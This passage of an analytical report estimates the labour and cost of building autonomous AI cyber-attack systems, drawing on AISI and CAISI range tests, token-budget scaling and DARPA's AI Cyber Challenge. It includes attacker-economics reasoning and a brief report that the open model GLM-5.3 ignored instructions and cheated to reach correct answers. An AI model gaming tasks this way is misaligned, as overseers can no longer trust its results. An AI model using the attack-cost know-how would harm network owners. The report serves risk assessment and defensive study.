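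The contest was too easy to show a difference between them, though. The organisers picked challenges that an agent could solve without contacting other machines, and aimed for a difficulty at which an earlier agent would solve about half. The 17 hours also went into adapting two existing scaffolds, so they don't include the work of writing them.

The second contest had 62 challenges, and about two-thirds required the agent to interact with outside machines. The 500-hour scaffold solved 20 challenges and Palisade's Claude Code entry solved 5. Petrov and Volkov explain that they hadn't designed their set-up for such interaction. The entrant who had spent 17 hours didn't take part. The 500 hours of work therefore produced no extra solutions in the first contest but four times as many as Palisade's entry in the second, and much of that lead may have depended on support for interacting with outside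 machines. An estimator would want to know how many hours Palisade would have needed to add that support, but there is no record of this.

Petrov and Volkov also recall an earlier project on InterCode, the Princeton team's main benchmark. Previous researchers had reported a success rate of up to 40 per cent with GPT-4o, and Palisade's team reached 92 per cent after five weeks of elicitation. The project had four authors, but the five weeks are elapsed time, so the hours worked can only be estimated. One to four people working full-time would have spent 200 to 800 hours, or roughly 4 to 15 hours per percentage point. The total could be lower if nobody worked on it full-time. The hours per point also probably varied, with the first few fixes raising the score much more than the last few.

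Other large gains were reported without the hours they took. Google's Project Zero raised two scores on a security benchmark from 5 to 100 per cent and from 24 to 76 per cent with changes that Petrov and Volkov call straightforward. In the university contest, the developers of the security assistant went back to the five challenges it had failed and solved two of them by stepping in occasionally, including three times on one challenge. This raised its score from 4,900 to 5,700 points. Tang and colleagues don't report how long the developers watched the agent before they knew what to do.

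The easiest gains in this evidence come from running an agent again, giving it direct access to ordinary tools, and fixing whatever stops it from using them. A competent person could probably make these changes in hours or days if the rest of the system already existed. Beyond these changes, results vary so much by task and model that a fixed rate of improvement per hour would be meaningless.

METR (2026) has since proposed comparing people and AI agents by an "expenditure horizon", the amount of money at which spending on human work and spending on an AI agent produce equal progress. Calculating it requires a curve showing how results improve with spending on the agent, and an estimate of how much more people would achieve with a little more time. The Princeton experiment supplies something close to the curve for InterCode, but the researchers would have had to record their hours to supply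 the estimate.

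## The UK AI Security Institute's tests of open-weight models

The Princeton team's model was far weaker than the open-weight models available now. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested several of the newer ones with a simple scaffold and no model-specific engineering. Its results give a rough idea of how far an attacker could get with very little labour beyond running the model, although AISI's aim was to measure how far open models trail closed ones.

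### GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro

AISI's July 2026 comparison, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, covers two Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. AISI gave them 70 narrow tasks, each testing a particular skill, such as finding a flaw in a website or working out what a compiled program does. A technical person who knows little about security could do 18 of the tasks, while 25 require about one to three years of experience in the field, 19 require three to ten years, and 8 require more than ten. The models had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens (short chunks of text) per attempt.

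GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026 and did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as the best closed models from four months earlier, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. In AISI's internal tests from 2025, open models had lagged by 6 to 10 months. AISI also ran its full set of 96 tasks with a limit of 50 million tokens, and each open model still matched the same closed ones, so the small budget doesn't explain the result. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran different tests and also found GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6 (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026).

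The gap was wider on a longer task. The Last Ones is a cyber range, a simulated company network with about 20 machines. A full attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours. Each model started with access to the network and had 100 million tokens per run, and AISI averaged its progress over ten runs. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was also seven months older and wasn't among the best closed models at cyber attacks. AISI considers this weaker evidence than the narrow tasks because it has only a few ranges. It estimates an overall lag of 4 to 7 months.

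The open models were also cheaper to run:

| Models compared | One 100-million-token run on the range | One narrow task that both models always solved |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 | $85 and $46 | $15.17 and $6.12 |
| Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | $85 and $1.19 | $12.50 and $0.28 |

These figures use the developers' advertised prices, but AISI ran the open models through other companies, so the actual costs may have differed. The two columns also seem inconsistent. At the range's price per token, $15.17 would buy about 18 million tokens, but five attempts at 2.5 million tokens each total only 12.5 million. This may be because long runs reread a lot of earlier text, which providers bill at a discount. The figures are therefore more reliable for comparing models than for comparing kinds of task.

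### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

Within weeks, on 16 July, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released a stronger model, Kimi K3, and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole range in one of ten runs.

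That one run raises the average. The other nine must have ended at about step 15 on average, slightly less than halfway. They had probably done well under half of the work, because the later steps are harder. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* points out that these steps need longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge.

One success in ten runs is also poor evidence of reliability, because it is statistically compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent. The best closed models had finished the range in six or seven of ten runs. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directs it to and gives it initial access.

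The two institutes also tested Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, a set of 41 real flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. A model scores points for each stage it reaches in turning a flaw into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, in which the attacker can run any code on the target, while the leading closed models reached it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. The institutes based their estimate of Kimi K3's overall ability on this benchmark alone, because the model's hosting arrangements limited which tests they could run.

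By September, Z.ai had released GLM-5.3. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that CAISI called it the most capable open-weight model for cyber attacks. They published their analysis through Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, and found that GLM-5.3 could build complete working exploits by itself. Anthropic had first announced this ability in its own Claude Mythos Preview about five months earlier.

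Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models, had more modest results. GLM-5.3 completed 3 of its 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, which is the most lenient standard of success. This was still the best performance Irregular had recorded from an open model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). In separate tests, the model repeatedly ignored instructions and reached some correct answers by cheating, according to Pogorelec's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). Anyone who relied on such a model would have to check what it had done, and success rates don't include that work.

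Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares GLM-5.3 with the best closed models on an index compiled by the research group Epoch AI. The lag it reports is near the top of AISI's range from July, but the two methods differ too much to show whether the gap has widened.

Users get much of the improvement from these releases without doing any engineering. On The Last Ones, a model released in June reached step 11 on average, and one released in July reached step 17. Someone with a working scaffold could probably have obtained most of that gain by switching models and fixing whatever broke. An estimate of the labour needed to reach a given step could therefore be out of date within weeks.

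### Why the scores say little about further work

AISI did no elicitation specific to the open models, so its scores are close to what a user gets from a standard scaffold on the first day. They don't show how much further weeks or months of work would add. AISI thinks its tests "slightly" underestimate the open models' best performance but gives no measurement to support this. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), also from AISI, says that custom scaffolds and elicitation can substantially shift a model's measured ability. Palisade more than doubled an earlier InterCode score with five weeks of work, which suggests that this is true of at least some tests. A month of engineering might have taken GLM-5.2 from step 11 to step 13, or to the end of the range.

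AISI also knowingly lowers models' scores by limiting them to 2.5 million tokens. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that the limit makes results comparable over time but understates what recent models can do. Without the limit, the best closed models solve so many of the narrow tasks that AISI can't estimate how long a task they can handle.

The labour needed to get a better result depends on why a model stalls, which AISI couldn't determine. GLM-5.2 reached step 7 of The Last Ones with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, where it got stuck. It may have lacked the security skill for the next step, or it may have lost track of a long plan. When a model loses track of its plan, a builder can often help by improving the scaffold's memory or dividing the work into smaller pieces. A missing skill is harder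 to supply and may require a specialised tool, an expert's help or a better model.

Poor planning may explain why GLM-5.2 stalled. It matched Opus 4.6 on short tasks but fell behind on the long one. According to Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, models commonly do well on individual tasks but fail when they have to sequence tasks or recover from their own mistakes. But the step where GLM-5.2 stalled may also have needed something that the narrow tasks don't test. AISI could check by starting the model at that point with a clean record. If it then got past the next step, the length of the task would be the likelier cause.

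Even running an open model properly takes some work. CAISI put GLM-5.2 on its own cloud servers, chose a compressed version of the weights, applied the settings recommended by the developer, Z.ai, and then reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check its setup. Leaving out a prompt that Z.ai recommends lowered scores on mathematics tests by 5 to 10 per cent. Someone who knows about such setup problems can fix them quickly, but a newcomer may not notice that anything is wrong. Neither institute reports how many hours its staff spent.

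### Larger token budgets

A system's owner can let it run for longer instead of improving it. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports tests in which AISI and Irregular ran older and newer models on their own private tasks with far higher limits than usual, 50 million tokens per attempt at AISI and 1,000 rounds at Irregular. The models solved about 8 per cent of AISI's tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Models released from November 2025 onwards made good use of limits 10 to 50 times higher than evaluators typically allowed.

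The success rate rose roughly logarithmically with the token budget, so each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points. AISI suggests, as an illustration, that a model with a 5 per cent success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30 per cent at 50 million. That 25-fold increase is between four and five doublings, each adding about 5 points. At the same rate, gaining another 25 points would take another 25-fold increase, to 1.25 billion tokens per attempt.

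McFadyen and colleagues tested when extra tokens stop helping. On 71 capture-the-flag tasks, all ten closed models were still improving at 50 million tokens, although the researchers counted any gain above one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens as improvement. On The Last Ones, three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. The exceptions were the oldest model, Sonnet 4.5, which seems to have reached the limit of its ability, and the newest, Mythos Preview, which had already completed most of the range.

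Other results in the same paper suggest that this one does not extend to every kind of work. On a set of programming tasks, nearly doubling an already large budget, from 16 million to 30 million tokens, added only 0.3 percentage points. Splitting a fixed budget into ten separate attempts also helped little on tasks where the model works in a persistent environment, with average gains of 3 to 6 points on three benchmarks. None of the three benchmarks tested cyber attacks, but the results suggest that the Princeton team's gains from repetition may not carry over to newer models and longer tasks.

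Money alone didn't produce these gains. The scaffolds at AISI and Irregular condensed older parts of the record so that a model could keep working after filling its context window. Somebody had to write that feature, and AISI can't say how much of the improvement came from the scaffold rather than the models. But AISI's public testing software now includes the feature, so the next user can have it with almost no extra engineering.

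### Cost per success

Longer runs cost more, including the ones that fail. Irregular proposed measuring this by cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. AISI recommends calculating it at several budget limits, because a single limit can be badly chosen. In this invented example, a team makes ten attempts at a task and stops each one when it succeeds or reaches the limit:

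| Limit per attempt | Total cost | Successes | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | $50 | 1 | $50 |
| $20 | $160 | 4 | $40 |
| $100 | $600 | 6 | $100 |

Most attempts end before the model has made progress if the limit is $5, while a $100 limit means the team spends a lot on attempts that have already gone wrong. The cost is lowest at a limit between the two, and AISI and Irregular found curves of this shape on their harder tasks. The last two successes in the example cost $220 each, although the average was $100.

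With a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI's runs cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. The average cost of Irregular's runs ranged from under $1 for easy challenges to nearly $100 for a few of the hardest.

In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) report similar figures for open models, using a simple scaffold on 39 Cybench challenges. With a limit of $0.80 per attempt, DeepSeek's V4 Flash solved 76 per cent of them, at $1.03 per solved challenge. With a limit of $2.10, it solved 86 per cent, at $1.45. The four extra solutions therefore cost about $4.60 each, more than four times as much as those found with the lower limit. These figures appear to cover three attempts at every challenge, so a single success would cost about a third as much. With the $2.10 limit, the closed model GPT-5.5 solved 94 per cent at $1.16 each, which was cheaper than V4 Flash with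 the same limit but more expensive than V4 Flash with the $0.80 limit.

These figures leave out people's time and the faults that someone has to deal with. In 117 attempts with another open model, Kassianik and colleagues counted six failures caused by the hosting provider or the connection to it.

A series of attempts can cost far more than the one that works. In a defensive exercise, AISI had several models look for weaknesses in a shared computing system. One model found a five-step route to other users' data for under £150 in tokens. The whole project cost up to £1,000, partly because AISI was comparing models. A headline about the exercise could accurately give either figure.

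### Where money stops replacing labour

Engineering pays for itself only if it saves enough on running costs. Suppose an engineer in the invented example spends two weeks, at a cost of $5,000, on a scaffold that cuts the cost per success from $40 to $20. The team would recover the $5,000 after 250 successes. A criminal group with thousands of potential victims might make that investment, but someone who needs only one success would do better to pay for more attempts.

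Repeated runs help only if the system can already succeed now and then. At $46 a run, ten attempts by GLM-5.2 at The Last Ones would cost $460, and it did not finish the range in any reported test. A bigger budget might not change that, because a stalled model can use any number of tokens on the same step. Repeated runs are more promising with Kimi K3, a better model. If its true success rate is one in ten, 22 runs would give a 90 per cent chance of at least one success, so an attacker could pay for more runs on this range instead of doing more engineering. At GLM-5.2's price, those runs would cost about $1,000, which is RAND's budget ceiling for an amateur.

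The bill is small partly because failed attempts have no consequences on the range. The Last Ones has no active defenders or defensive tools, and actions that would set off an alarm carry no penalty. Its designers also built in a route for the attacker to find. On a real network, one alarm could make the other 21 runs worthless. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* calls for tests with active defenders because models may soon solve nearly all capture-the-flag tasks, and perhaps nearly everything on ranges of passive, vulnerable systems.

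An attacker with a single target needs only one success, so engineering is hard to justify as a saving. But if the target is well defended, repeated attempts may be impossible. To raise the chance that the first attempt works, the attacker then needs a better model or more engineering, and probably somewhere realistic to practise. The range tests don't measure how much labour that would take. They also start with the attacker already inside the network, so they leave out the work of getting in.

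Newer closed models can now do some of the remaining engineering work. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models completed a much harder range, with stronger security and no planted route, in every run that finished. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours and $168. The models built or repaired their own tools, which is one of the main jobs a human engineer would otherwise do. AISI had not seen this on its ranges before. It had switched off the models' safeguards, and a set-up mistake gave the models extra access at the start, but the result is still a large advance on any from the spring.

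No open-weight model has matched this in a published test. If the six-to-seven-month lag holds, one might do so around the middle of 2027. AISI warned in July that its measured lag can't be used to predict whether open models will repeat the biggest recent jumps. But GLM-5.3 built exploits in September, which suggests that open models can repeat some of those jumps fairly quickly.

Constantin also reports that Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure. A test environment can therefore take far longer to build than a model takes to beat it, although an attacker who wanted to rehearse against a realistic copy of one network could probably make do with something simpler.

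Evaluators also deal with faults that an attacker's system would have to handle by itself. When a single call to a model ran past 90 minutes, McFadyen and colleagues discarded that attempt and reran it, which is reasonable for measuring what a model can do. A system that has to work unattended needs software to detect and recover from such faults, which someone has to write and test.

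## DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge: what it took to make autonomous systems keep running

Seven teams spent a year building software of that kind for the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition that DARPA, the American military's research agency, ran from 2023 to 2025. Their systems used language models to find and repair flaws in other people's programs, and in the final they had to run for about six days without human help. The contest was defensive, and nearly all the models were commercial. But the organisers published the budgets and scores, the teams released their code, and several competitors wrote about what broke. Together, these form the fullest public record of the work of building autonomous security systems around language models.

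### Rules and budgets

Forty-two teams entered, and a semifinal in August 2024 cut them to seven. Each finalist received $2 million to spend the next year improving its system, according to Trail of Bits (2025), the New York security company that came second. The final began on 26 June 2025. It lasted 142.7 hours, according to *SoK*, a systematic study of the contest by Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026).

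During that time, the organisers sent each system 53 challenges based on real open-source software, 48 of which counted towards the score. The programs ranged from 16,000 to 4.9 million lines of code, and the organisers had planted 63 flaws in them. A system earned up to 2 points for an input that made a program crash, up to 6 for a patch that fixed the flaw, and up to 7 for correctly linking its findings, with more points for faster answers.

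Wrong submissions reduced a team's score for the whole challenge. The organisers multiplied the score by 1 − (1 − r)^4, where r is the share of the team's submissions that were correct. A team that was right 90 per cent of the time lost almost nothing, one that was right 50 per cent of the time lost 6 per cent, and one that was right 40 per cent of the time lost 13 per cent.

Each team could spend $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on model use in the final. *ATLANTIS*, the winning team's technical report (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025), lists a further $100,000 of computing and $150,000 of model credits for development. Teams also had three unscored practice rounds between April and June 2025, with 2, 15 and 30 challenges.

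Building the systems cost far more than running them. In *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, Carney says the seven teams spent $359,000 on computing and models in the final. Their grants for the preceding year came to $14 million, about 39 times as much.

The best-known cost figure from the contest leaves out those grants. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) gives an average of about $152 per task, which Carney explains is the cost of each successful find, patch, assessment or link. Even as a running cost, the figure is hard to reproduce. Zhang and colleagues list 590 submissions after removing duplicates, some of them wrong. Dividing the $359,000 by 590 gives about $600 each, so DARPA probably counted duplicates as successes.

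### How many people worked on the systems

The headcounts in the table come from the teams. Sources include the author list of the winner's technical report and the names in Trail of Bits' *Buckle Up, Buttercup* (2025) and FuzzingBrain's *All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain* (2025). Shellphish's figure comes from UCSB, one of its universities, and 42-b3yond-6ug's comes from *Two-year Recap* by lkmidas, a core member. For the number of parts, *OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) counts separately packaged components.

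| Team | Score | People | Parts | Spending in the final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | 46 authors | 9 or more | $103,300 |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | 14 named, 5 of them only for the semifinal | 14 or more | $39,600 |
| Theori | 210.7 | Not stated | 1 | $31,800 |
| All You Need Is a Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | 8 named | 4 | $75,400 |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | "Dozens of students" over two years | 53 | $57,800 |
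| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | About 15 full-time, plus a few hired programmers | 16 | $39,800 |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | Not stated | 3 or more | $7,800 |

Only the entry for 42-b3yond-6ug can be converted into labour. Fifteen people working full-time from the semifinal to the final, about ten and a half months, would have put in roughly 160 person-months, or 24,000 hours. That excludes the hired programmers and the whole first year. The figure relies on one member's recollection, and the members were students and professors, whose full-time hours may differ from a company's. Even so, it makes Trail of Bits' estimate of "thousands of hours" for all seven systems combined look much too low.

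The other headcounts list names without hours, so a professor who advised the team and a student who gave up a year of coursework each count as one person. The $2 million grant is no better a measure of labour, since teams of eight and 46 people received the same amount. The teams also built on different amounts of earlier work. Trail of Bits rebuilt its system almost from scratch for the final, while Lacrosse updated one that was nearly ten years old.

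Published code sizes are even rarer. Trail of Bits reported that the patch-writing part of its system had fewer than 6,000 lines of Python, for which basic COCOMO gives at most 16 person-months. The code of all seven systems is public, so anyone could count the rest. Counting 42-b3yond-6ug's code would be most useful, because its labour is roughly known. By the formula, 160 person-months corresponds to about 55,000 lines. A much shorter system would support the suspicion that COCOMO underestimates the effort for software that is short but needs a lot of testing.

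### Systems that stopped

Zhang and colleagues had access to the organisers' database and the code of all seven systems, and they consulted every team. They concluded that stability "accounts for most of the score gap". Team Atlanta's system scored in all seven phases of the final. Trail of Bits' and Theori's systems were competitive early on, but Trail of Bits' gained little after the third phase and Theori's gained little after the fourth. Lacrosse's system was largely inactive after the early phases.

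The likely causes were mundane. One challenge used Wireshark, a large program for analysing network traffic. Its 47 compiled test programs took up about 21 gigabytes each, nearly a terabyte in total, which could fill a system's disks and crash it. Zhang and colleagues think this most likely explains the failures of both Trail of Bits' and Theori's systems, but they can't confirm it because teams uploaded only some of their logs. Theori's system also seems to have still been working on first-phase challenges during the third phase. Lacrosse found that the machine that assigned its tasks had run out of memory and never recovered.

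Some systems kept running but did not work as intended. 42-b3yond-6ug earned the second-highest score for finding flaws but lost most of its patch points because of a bug in how its system submitted patches. Shellphish set its model budget incorrectly, which may be why it spent only $2,900 of the $50,000 available. Even the winning system kept signaling that it was running while it did nothing on one Java project, which contained 7 of the 63 planted flaws.

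Hours before the deadline, Team Atlanta also noticed a bug that could have stopped its system from patching anything. The system skipped patches for any file with "fuzz" in its path, because in earlier challenges those files belonged to the testing tools. In a test, however, the organisers had put "ossfuzz" at the start of every project's name, so every path contained the word. The team later found that the names in the final didn't contain it, so the bug would have done no harm there.

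Stability doesn't explain the whole ranking. Fuzzing Brain, Shellphish and 42-b3yond-6ug avoided the long outages but still finished behind two systems that had largely stopped scoring around halfway. Theori lost 16.3 points for wrong submissions and finished 8.7 points behind Trail of Bits, so it would have come second without those penalties. The study doesn't calculate the points lost to each outage, so "most" is a judgement. Zhang and several co-authors also helped build the winning system. Their explanation is still plausible, because the scores stop rising when the outages begin.

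### How far ordinary techniques would have gone

To find out which flaws the systems should have been able to handle, Zhang and colleagues tried simple tools on all 63 flaws after the contest. Fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of altered inputs until one makes it crash, found 34. A minimal patching agent fixed 31 for $222 in model use, and Claude Code fixed 33 for $120.

About half the flaws were therefore within reach of a single standard technique. The researchers concluded that a system applying these techniques reliably would have finished in the top three.

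That conclusion is an extrapolation from easier conditions. The researchers ran the fuzzing only on test programs that they knew could reach a flaw, and they gave the patching agents an input that triggered it. They also counted a flaw as solved if any of three runs succeeded. Between 38 and 46 per cent of the patches that passed every automatic check were wrong, and a person needed about a week per agent to find this out. A contest entry would have had nobody to check its patches, although under the scoring rule it would have lost only a few per cent of its points at that error rate.

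More advanced methods helped six of the seven systems find between 7 and 16 flaws that plain fuzzing had missed, mostly thanks to language models. But some ambitious engineering contributed little. Team Atlanta built a component that works out mathematically which inputs will reach a given piece of code, including a Java version written from scratch. It produced only 1.7 per cent of the system's results, according to Chin and colleagues. The team could hardly have known this in advance, so an estimate of labour has to include work that produces few results.

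### Where the testing time went

The practice rounds exposed faults that the teams' own tests had missed. Trail of Bits had the best system in the first round, where it used about $1,000 of its budget. In the second round, a filename-length problem stopped the system after 3 of 18 challenges. When the team later reproduced the round, the system succeeded on all 18.

lkmidas, who was the main tester for 42-b3yond-6ug, describes a year of such faults:

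- In the first practice round, the collection of test inputs grew so large that compressing it took far too long, and part of the system stopped working halfway through.
- One component couldn't read code written in a newer version of the C language. Upgrading its compiler broke the method it relied on, so the team had to devise a new one.
- In the second round, the system hit limits on how often it could call the models, and its message queue crashed under the load.
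- Each time the organisers changed the rules or an interface, something broke that took a day or two to fix.

Building the tests took substantial work. The team collected more than 200 known flaws in over 80 projects, but only about 80 flaws in 40 projects were usable. The team usually restarted testing whenever somebody added a feature, so the whole system rarely ran for long without interruption. For much of the year, new faults appeared so often that the team had little time to measure how well the system found flaws.

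The team built the parts for selecting which patches to submit last, because the organisers settled the rules on duplicates only after the third practice round. In a post written the day before the results, lkmidas called testing them so close to the deadline "a nightmare". The team lost most of its patch points because of a bug in the submission process, so too little testing may well have been the reason.

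METR would probably call many of these failures spurious, since a small fix removes them permanently. Most of the work is in finding them. It takes about a hundred test runs to see a fault that occurs in one run in a hundred, and no team could rehearse a six-day run that many times.

### Why long chains fail

Suppose a job has 32 steps, the same number as AISI's simulated company network, and each step has a 95 per cent chance of success, regardless of what happens in the others. The system finishes only if every step succeeds, so its chance of finishing is 0.95³², or about 19 per cent. If each step succeeds 99 per cent of the time, the chance rises to 72 per cent. To finish nine jobs in ten, the system needs a success rate of 99.7 per cent at each step.

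Retries can change this completely, but only under certain conditions:

| After a failed step | Success per step | Chance of finishing 32 steps |
|---|---|---|
| No retry | 95% | 19% |
| One retry, as likely to work as the first attempt | 99.75% | 92% |
| One retry, but the system detects only half its failures | 97.4% | 43% |
| One retry that works half the time, because the cause often persists | 97.5% | 44% |

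A single retry therefore helps a great deal if the system can detect that a step has failed, undo any damage and try again with a fair chance of success. Each of these abilities takes engineering. Detecting failure was easier than usual in the contest because a crash proves that an input works. It is much harder when a step produces a plausible but wrong result, like the faulty patches that passed every automatic check.

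Retrying does little good when the cause of the failure is still there. If the disk is full, a second attempt on the same machine fails too. Team Atlanta tried to avoid this by running three flaw-finding systems that used different methods and shared as little as possible. If three systems each had a 19 per cent chance of finishing and failed independently, at least one would finish 48 per cent of the time. But real systems share more than their designers intend. Team Atlanta's redundancy didn't help on the Java project where nothing worked, presumably because all the relevant parts depended on whatever had failed.

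Errors that occur together can also make a long job more likely to succeed than the simple calculation suggests. In an extreme case, 5 per cent of runs start with a bad configuration that makes every step fail, while the other 95 per cent go perfectly. Each step succeeds 95 per cent of the time on average, but so does the whole job, compared with 19 per cent under the simple calculation. A builder in this situation should find the bad configuration, because adding retries to each step wouldn't help. The average success rate per step is therefore not enough to estimate how much labour a system still needs.

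### A small team with mostly AI-written code

All You Need Is a Fuzzing Brain, a team led from Texas A&M University, lists eight members, several of them professors. Its system found 28 flaws, patched 14 and came fourth, ahead of 42-b3yond-6ug, which had 15 full-time members, and Shellphish, which had dozens of students. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* (2025), a comparison based on interviews with the teams, estimated that AI had helped to write about 90 per cent of the code. Zhang and colleagues put the share at over 90 per cent.

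The design was simple, with four main services and 23 strategies for finding or fixing flaws. Each strategy was a separate script that needed little else to run, so if one failed, the others could continue. Theori went further, packaging its whole system as a single part, and came third. The most elaborate system, with 53 parts, came fifth after several faults. Seven teams are too few to prove that simpler systems do better, and the winner's system was complicated. But each connection between parts can break, and small teams have fewer people to maintain them.

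The team also used computing power to make up for its small size. It ran about 100 virtual machines and spent $490 for each point it scored, compared with $181 for Trail of Bits. In one round, it used up its OpenAI credits because some of its machines were analysing code that no test program could reach. Only 23 per cent of its patches were correct, and it lost 13.5 points for wrong submissions. A person reviewing the output could have caught some of these mistakes, but the rules didn't allow it.

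None of this shows how many hours the eight people worked. If all of them had worked full-time from the semifinal to the final, the total would have been 84 person-months, about half of 42-b3yond-6ug's. The professors almost certainly had other duties, so the actual total was probably lower. This is consistent with VoidLink, where AI seems to have greatly reduced the labour of writing code. But the team had the same year and the same three practice rounds as everyone else, so the contest can't show whether AI would have let it finish sooner.

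### Agents outside the contest

The contest's models are now old, and its tasks were specialised. *Resource Constraints and Performance in Agentic AI Systems* (Salman, Halgamuge and Susnjak, 2026) is a newer test of more ordinary work, in which two general-purpose agents, OpenClaw and NanoBot, were given 100 tasks. OpenClaw fully completed 31 per cent and NanoBot 25 per cent, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

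OpenClaw has a more elaborate scaffold than NanoBot, but the extra engineering didn't clearly improve its results. On a smaller set of 23 tasks, which the researchers monitored more closely, OpenClaw typically took three times as long and used 19 times as much memory, yet each agent fully completed 26 per cent. However, the researchers didn't keep full records of the models and settings in the main test, so the comparison can't isolate the scaffolds' effect.

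These figures measure completion rather than reliability, because each agent attempted each task in the main test only once. An agent that completes 31 per cent of tasks might complete the same ones every time or a different set on each run. A business could use the first kind of agent by giving it only the tasks it can do, but somebody would have to check everything the second kind did.

That checking is part of the work of using an agent, but benchmarks don't measure it. According to Salman and colleagues, an organisation benefits from an agent only if it can bear the cost of infrastructure, supervision, correction and risk control. Open-source software projects have already run into this problem. Chin and colleagues recount that the project behind curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, stopped offering rewards for reporting flaws after AI-written reports overwhelmed its reviewers.

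The contest needed the same kind of follow-up, because its systems had also found flaws that nobody had planted, and someone had to check that these were real before reporting them. The security company Ada Logics confirmed 27 after several rounds of testing and discussions with the teams, according to OpenSSF, an open-source security foundation. Before this checking, on the day they announced the results, DARPA and its partner agency for health research had offered each team another $200,000, a tenth of the earlier grant, to integrate its system into real software. The offer doesn't show how much work integration took, but it suggests that the organisers expected it to take considerable effort even after the systems had worked in the contest.

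### Running the released systems elsewhere

Anyone can download the seven systems, but Chin and colleagues found them "largely unusable outside their original teams" more than six months after the final. The main reason is that they depended on cloud infrastructure that the organisers had since shut down. The winning system needed more than 20 cloud machines and 42 tebibytes of storage. Each team had also built its own software for tracking model spending, testing patches and moving files, so parts from different systems don't work together.

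"Largely unusable" seems too strong a description of all seven systems. Chin and colleagues note that three teams had released standalone versions and a fourth had published instructions for running its system locally. Trail of Bits offers a version for laptops, and the version described in *All You Need Is a Fuzzing Brain* (Huang, Sheng and colleagues) runs on a single virtual machine. Chin and colleagues also had a reason to emphasise the problem, because they were presenting a replacement, a common framework called OSS-CRS. But their account of the winning system is credible, because several of them had built it.

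They moved three of its flaw-finding parts to the new framework and recorded the labour:

| Part of the winning system | Work to move it |
|---|---|
| For Java programs | About 1 person-day |
| For several languages | About 3 person-days |
| For C programs | More than 4 person-days |

The total is a little over eight person-days, or less than half a person-month. The C part took longest because the team had tied it most closely to the contest's infrastructure. The resulting system ran on one 32-core machine, with a limit of $50 in model use for a day's search of each project. It found ten previously unknown flaws in eight open-source projects. At the time of writing, the projects' maintainers had fixed three and confirmed one more.

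Eight days would probably be far too low an estimate for someone else. The people who did the work already knew the code, and they needed to understand how its parts fitted together before changing anything. They also left out some components, including the one that had contributed 1.7 per cent of the results. Most importantly, the figure excludes the time they spent building OSS-CRS. They had earlier tried running each system inside a single container, but abandoned that design because it made faults hard to trace and resources hard to control.

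The framework now exists, though, so the next team doesn't have to build it. The first team to make a complex system portable might spend months on it and the tenth only a week, so an estimate based on one would be wrong for the other. Some problems also remain after a system is moved. Chin and colleagues found that assumptions suited to the contest, such as which version of a tool was already installed, often failed on new projects.

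### How much of this applies to attackers

An attacker would have less to build. Attackers don't need patches, which earned Team Atlanta 171 of its points and contributed to nearly all of the 136 it earned for linking findings. Patching needed its own agents and tests, and checking a single patch to a large program could take ten minutes or more. An attacker can also discard wrong results without losing points, and doesn't have to handle dozens of unrelated programs in six days.

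Letting a person intervene saves the most engineering effort. Someone watching Trail of Bits' system could have restarted it after the filename fault, and someone watching 42-b3yond-6ug's might have noticed that it was sending out very few patches. Much of the year's testing was necessary only because nobody could intervene in the final. A group with an operator at the keyboard could accept a far less stable system, but it would need that person's time for every operation.

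Models have also improved since the teams used ones such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and Zhang and colleagues expect stronger models to allow simpler systems. Someone starting today would probably need less code than the finalists did. The newest closed models can build and repair some of their own tools.

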